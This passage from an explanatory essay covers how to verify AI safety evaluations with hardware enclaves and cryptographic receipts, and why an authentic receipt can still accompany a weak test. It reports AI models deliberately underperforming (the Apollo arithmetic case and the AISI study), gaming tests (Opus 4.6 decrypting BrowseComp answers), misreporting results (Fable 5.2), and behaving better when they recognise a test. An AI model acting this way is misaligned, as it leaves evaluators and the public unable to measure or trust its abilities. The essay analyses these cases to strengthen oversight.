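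The research papers are also more optimistic than the manufacturers. Trask and colleagues write that a cloud company couldn't recover the data even by physically inspecting the memory. Schnabl and colleagues intend their design to stop physical attackers, though they cite published breaks of enclaves. An evaluator would be wise to rely on the manufacturers' more cautious claims, since manufacturers have a commercial reason to promise more.

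An attacker who extracted a chip's signing key could sign attestations for enclaves that don't exist, with whatever hashes the relying party expects. The manufacturer can revoke the chip's certificate, but only after somebody discovers the theft.

The simplest defence is to put the machine where neither side can tamper with it, such as a neutral data centre with guards and cameras. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart studied how rival countries might check each other's AI systems. They warned that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced governments, but argued that physical inspections can often make up for weaknesses in the technology. They also discussed adding a secure processor to existing chips, in a casing that destroys the chip if anyone opens it, and thought one version could be designed and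 tested in under two years.

Most hospitals don't need protection from a foreign intelligence service. But a false pass can be very valuable, and a developer that has spent billions of dollars on a model could afford to hire a skilled laboratory to attack the hardware.

### Using more than one kind of chip

A test can run separately on enclaves from several manufacturers, and each relying party can then decide which attestations to believe. Bicakci also recommends using more than one manufacturer when the stakes are high.

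This makes a result harder to forge but secrets easier to steal. Suppose an evaluator uses three kinds of enclave, each with a 5% chance that an attacker has secretly broken it, and that the chances are independent. If a relying party accepts a score only when all three attestations agree, the attacker can forge it only by breaking all three, and the chance of that is

0.05³ = 0.000125

or one in 8,000. But the weights and questions have to go into all three enclaves, and breaking any one of them is enough to steal them. The chance of that is

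1 − 0.95³ ≈ 0.14

or about 14%, compared with 5% for a single enclave. Schnabl and colleagues recognise this trade-off. It suggests using several kinds of chip for public tests of public models, where forgery is the only worry, and one well-guarded kind when the weights are valuable.

Using chips from three manufacturers doesn't help if the same person controls everything that runs on them. Ristea and Mavroudis caution that attestation doesn't protect against a provider that controls the whole attestation system.

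Zero-knowledge proofs avoid most of these problems, because a proof is valid no matter who owns the machine or opens its case, but they are much more expensive. At Nvidia's figure of 5% overhead, a test that normally costs $100 would cost $105 in an enclave and between $7,200 and $9,400 with FlashProve. An evaluator could combine the two methods by running the whole secret test in an enclave and asking the developer for proofs of a few answers to questions that no longer need to stay secret.

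Researchers are also looking for evidence that doesn't depend on a key inside a chip. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, with topics including repeating a computation elsewhere to check it and using analogue sensors.

### Models spread over many chips

Enclaves are less ready for the largest models, which don't fit on one chip. The pilot's H100 had 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes, so it needs at least 13 such chips just to hold the weights. Trask and colleagues say that frontier models are growing beyond trillions of weights.

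When a model is spread over 13 chips, the evaluator has to check an attestation from each chip and know that the group contains no others. The connections between the chips also need encryption, because the chips constantly exchange intermediate results. If any chip in the group is not a genuine enclave, its operator can read part of the model and perhaps the questions, or alter the results that the chip passes to the others.

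In June 2025, Schnabl and colleagues wrote that enclaves did not support several GPUs working together. The hardware has since improved, and Nvidia says its newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, can protect traffic between GPUs. But Trask and colleagues still describe a double-blind test on a large cluster as the next milestone, and no such test seems to have been reported.

Engineers will probably solve the hardware problem before evaluators and developers solve code review. Software that coordinates hundreds of chips is longer and more valuable than software for one, so developers will want to black out more of it. The pilot's participants could not get all of Gemini's code onto the agreed list, even for a small model on a single chip.

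For now, a developer could offer evaluators a smaller model from the same family, or a quantized copy that fits on one chip. An evaluator could test it with good hardware protection at little cost, but the score would apply only to that model. A larger model may be able to give dangerous help that the smaller one can't, and a customer who buys the larger one would still be relying on a test run without that protection.

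## What can go wrong when every receipt is valid?

A model can pass an honestly run test and still be dangerous. The test may be too easy or about the wrong thing, the evaluator may fail to elicit everything the model can do, or the model may recognise the test and behave better than usual. Afterwards, a customer may give the model tools or instructions that the evaluator never saw. The developer may also have set the pass mark. Receipts and enclaves can't fix these problems, because in each case the files are authentic and the arithmetic is correct.

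### Weak tests and weak efforts

A hospital chatbot could refuse every dangerous request in a test and still give patients the wrong doses, if nobody tested doses. Even a test on the right subject may be too easy to show what a model can't do. In its June evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) used 38 of METR's hardest software tasks to try to put an upper bound on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed, and METR couldn't establish the bound.

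METR still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. METR based this partly on the trend from earlier models and a little information from Anthropic. A receipt could cover the 38 results, but not METR's judgement about the trend.

An evaluator can also miss an ability by not trying hard enough. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of producing a working cyberattack each time someone asks. An evaluator who asks 20 times has a 67% chance (0.98²⁰) of seeing no working attack, and might report that the model can't produce one. A criminal who asks 500 times is almost certain to get one. Better instructions or extra software could also raise the 2% chance. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to test the next version, Mythos 5.1, before its release, while customers have months.

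### Models that recognise the test

Anthropic has measured how often its models' behaviour depends on recognising a test. The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the figures from the company's own report on Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator examined each transcript from an automated audit with tools that read the model's internal activity. A judge then scored the transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts. The figures for earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

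The blogger's complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The size of the change matters a great deal. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in 10% of conversations that it takes to be real and 1% of those that it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80% of the test conversations, the evaluator will measure

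0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%

and the model will pass a test with a limit of 3%. Its users will get dangerous help 10% of the time.

An experiment on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, suggests that recognising a test can improve a model's behaviour. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) describes how researchers suppressed patterns of internal activity associated with content seeming fake or suspicious. The model then mentioned being tested much less often and misbehaved more. Suppressing part of a model's activity can also disrupt it in other ways, but Hobbhahn points out that this is what one would expect if the model had been behaving well because it recognised the tests.

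In a simpler experiment, the blogger peralice (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026) gave Anthropic's models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's rate of cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

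In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests with how they handled similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's true purpose changed its success rate substantially, and telling it a false purpose changed the rate substantially in the opposite direction.

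These results are compatible because peralice's line told Fable both that it was facing a benchmark and what the benchmark measured. They also mean that nobody can correct a score by assuming that models always behave better when tested. A model that misunderstands a test's purpose may fail the test but be safe in use.

Recognising a test can also help a model cheat on it. BrowseComp tests how well a model can find obscure information on the web, and its answers are available online in encrypted form. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases where the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. A receipt for such a run would still have contained the correct hashes for the model, the questions and the scoring program.

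One remedy is to make tests more like ordinary use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, a paper from OpenAI, describes testing a new model on real conversations from a recent model, with identifying details removed. The new model has less reason to suspect a test because the conversations came from users. But Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that sampling ordinary interactions doesn't let evaluators anticipate new problems before they happen. The developer also holds the conversations, so an outside evaluator would have to trust it to supply a fair sample.

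Evaluators also cannot count on a model to reveal its suspicions. Steinhardt said that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person they were talking to, but that newer models' reasoning no longer showed this.

### Models that underperform on purpose

In a test for dangerous abilities, a low score is a pass, so a model that hides an ability passes. Apollo Research, a London group that studies deception by AI models, reported an example in December 2024. It gave models multiplication problems and documents to read beforehand. In one version, the documents warned that a model scoring above 50% would undergo training to remove its knowledge of arithmetic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 99% when it had a reason to do well and 34% when it had a reason to do badly.

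Apollo could see the gap because it ran both versions. An evaluator who saw only the 34% would have had an authentic score for the right model on the right questions. In a study published in December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute tested how well evaluators could detect such underperformance. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to underperform under certain conditions. A second team tried to identify those models but could not do so reliably.

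The most promising method was to train the suspect models further. A single correct demonstration of the task was enough to bring out the underperformers' full ability. But this sometimes improved ordinary models too, so a higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was hiding anything. The method also requires permission to train the model, which few outside evaluators have. Because people had deliberately made these models underperform, the study measures how hard they are to catch, not how often models underperform unprompted.

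### After the test

A hospital may connect a model to its pharmacy system, rewrite the model's instructions, or train it further on hospital records. With access to the pharmacy, a wrong dose that would only be a bad answer in a test could become an order. Further training can also weaken safeguards. In 2023, Qi and colleagues showed that training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, could undo much of its refusal training. They also found that training on harmless data made the model somewhat less safe.

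Developers have improved their safeguards since then, so the result is weak evidence of how fragile a current model is. A receipt that included hashes of the weights and instructions would show that the hospital had changed something, but finding out whether the change was dangerous would require another test of the complete system that doctors use.

### Who set the pass mark?

Anthropic updated its thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons between two of its risk reports in 2026, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). A company with a model to sell decides whether such updates make a threshold stricter, looser or just clearer.

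Critics objected more to a change in what happens when a model can't meet the standard. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic had dropped its unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it couldn't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He has a reasonable case, since a threshold written before a model exists may turn out to measure the wrong thing. But the company can use the same flexibility to pass a model that would have failed under the old rules.

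Small choices about a threshold can decide the result. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research was a doubling of the earlier pace of progress, and that in August the company said it had not reached that threshold. METR later put the indicator at 1.97, just short of a doubling. In November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, citing expectations for future models, not observations of current ones, so a correct proof that 1.97 is less than 2 would have been almost no help in determining the result.

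### METR and Anthropic's risk report

The August report concludes that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 15. In February, Anthropic had called this risk "very low". SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic raised the rating because of cybersecurity incidents involving its models.

The argument begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to misbehave without the company's tests and monitoring catching them. Much of the rest depends on this claim, because a search that finds nothing serious is good evidence that no serious problem exists if the models can't misbehave secretly, but weak evidence otherwise. Anthropic acknowledges among the report's limitations that the models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might recognize tests more often, than it believes.

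In their October review for METR, Jurkovic and colleagues said their best guess was that the risk was indeed low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

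These judgements are consistent, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerously misaligned, and that a safe model always gets a clean result. If a good assessment misses 10% of misaligned models, a clean result lowers the chance of misalignment to

(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 1.1%

If a poor assessment misses 80% of them, the same clean result lowers it only to

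(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9) ≈ 8.2%

So a reviewer who thinks the assessment is poor learns little from it. But if the model is so limited that it would have only a one in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe even if misaligned, the overall risk is about one in 12,000, and the reviewer can still agree that it is low. That agreement won't extend to a later model that gets the same clean result but would have a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe if misaligned, because the risk is then about one in 245.

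Receipts could have shown that Anthropic tested the right models and hadn't edited the results afterwards, but not whether its assessment misses 10% or 80% of misaligned models. METR's reviewers worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so both had a document with the same hash, yet they disagreed about how much it proved.

METR's reviewers saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published version, and these led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could have verified a signature on the published version without learning anything about those examples.

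Researchers could narrow the disagreement more with an experiment than with a receipt. They could train models to conceal harmful aims, then count how many the assessment catches. Anthropic's report already draws on the company's experience with models it trained to misbehave. But planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arise naturally, so METR and Anthropic could still disagree about what a good detection rate means.

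METR (2026) had raised a related objection in its March review of Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It disagreed mainly about how sensitive the alignment assessment was, given that the model might recognise tests.

### Evidence that a program can't check

METR's May review concerned a survey about how people used Anthropic's model, which Anthropic had cited as evidence that the model couldn't automate research. METR found that the summary had counted a missing response as a negative one, an error that a program could catch from the raw responses. METR also thought that the sample was too small, the answer options too coarse and the framing poor, and no program can settle how much those flaws matter. METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests.

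Trials with human participants have similar limits. Suppose 20 novices try a laboratory task with an AI model and 20 try it without one. Eight succeed with the model and four without it. The difference is 20 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 28, so the model may help a lot or not at all. A cryptographic proof could confirm this arithmetic, but not that the volunteers tried as hard as a terrorist would or that the task resembled making a weapon. Repeating the trial would take another 40 people.

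Inspecting a company's practices depends even more on judgement. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. Anthropic could sign its answers, but the signature wouldn't show that they were complete or that METR had asked the right questions. Experts can sign their judgements too, but they may still be wrong even if they all agree.

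### Publishing the reasons and the disagreements

Cotra, who works with METR, argues that companies' safety claims are currently too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluator wasn't lying, but they could form their own view of its judgements and tell which evaluators were competent and which were too friendly.

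That is the right aim, but it is hard to achieve when a company can withhold evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's November assessment. Giving a second competent evaluator confidential access would help. That evaluator could check whether it reaches the same conclusion, without anything being released to competitors.

If the second evaluator disagrees, the register should publish both opinions. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) set a precedent in October 2025 by publishing their assessment in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* alongside an internal review by two colleagues and an independent one by METR. METR also did well in May when it published its original review, a second review that took account of Anthropic's planned corrections, and an appendix on the differences. If it had published only the second review, readers couldn't have seen how weak the first version of the evidence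 was.

A judgement that depends on a model's limited capabilities should also expire on a set date, or sooner if the developer finishes a much more capable model. The October review appeared more than three months after the date that Anthropic's report covered. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes a better arrangement than a date alone, in which Anthropic's assessment extended to future models only within a specified scope. Someone independent of the developer should decide when a new model falls outside that scope, because the developer saves time and money by deciding that it doesn't.

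### Do receipts make weak tests look better?

A valid receipt might make a weak test seem more trustworthy than it is. A hospital's purchasing department may understand that a valid signature means nobody altered the result, but it could easily take "verified" to mean "safe". Developers would have little reason to correct the mistake. Buyers may also be less likely to ask whether the test questions were any good when the cryptography is impressive.

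Authentic records still help people expose weak tests. Chen could recalculate the inflated τ-bench scores because the agents' actions were on record. When peralice first read Fable 5.2's accounts of its work, the grading program seemed to have wrongly flagged an honest model for cheating. Comparing those accounts with the code showed that the model had misreported numbers in its own solutions. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz could discuss an instance of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources because Anthropic had disclosed it.

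In all three cases, someone read the contents of a record, which a critic can't do with a receipt that contains only hashes. So the reply is convincing for published tests and for secret ones that a skilled outsider is allowed to inspect. The worry is stronger for a secret test that nobody else ever sees, because the receipt makes buyers more confident without making the test any easier to criticise.

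Registers could reduce the danger by requiring more detail than a pass. An entry might read: "Harmful answers in 2.8% of single questions; limit of 3% set by the developer; no tools; second evaluator disagrees; expires with the next model." This is clumsier than a green tick, but a hospital planning to connect the model to its pharmacy would see from "no tools" that the test didn't cover that use.
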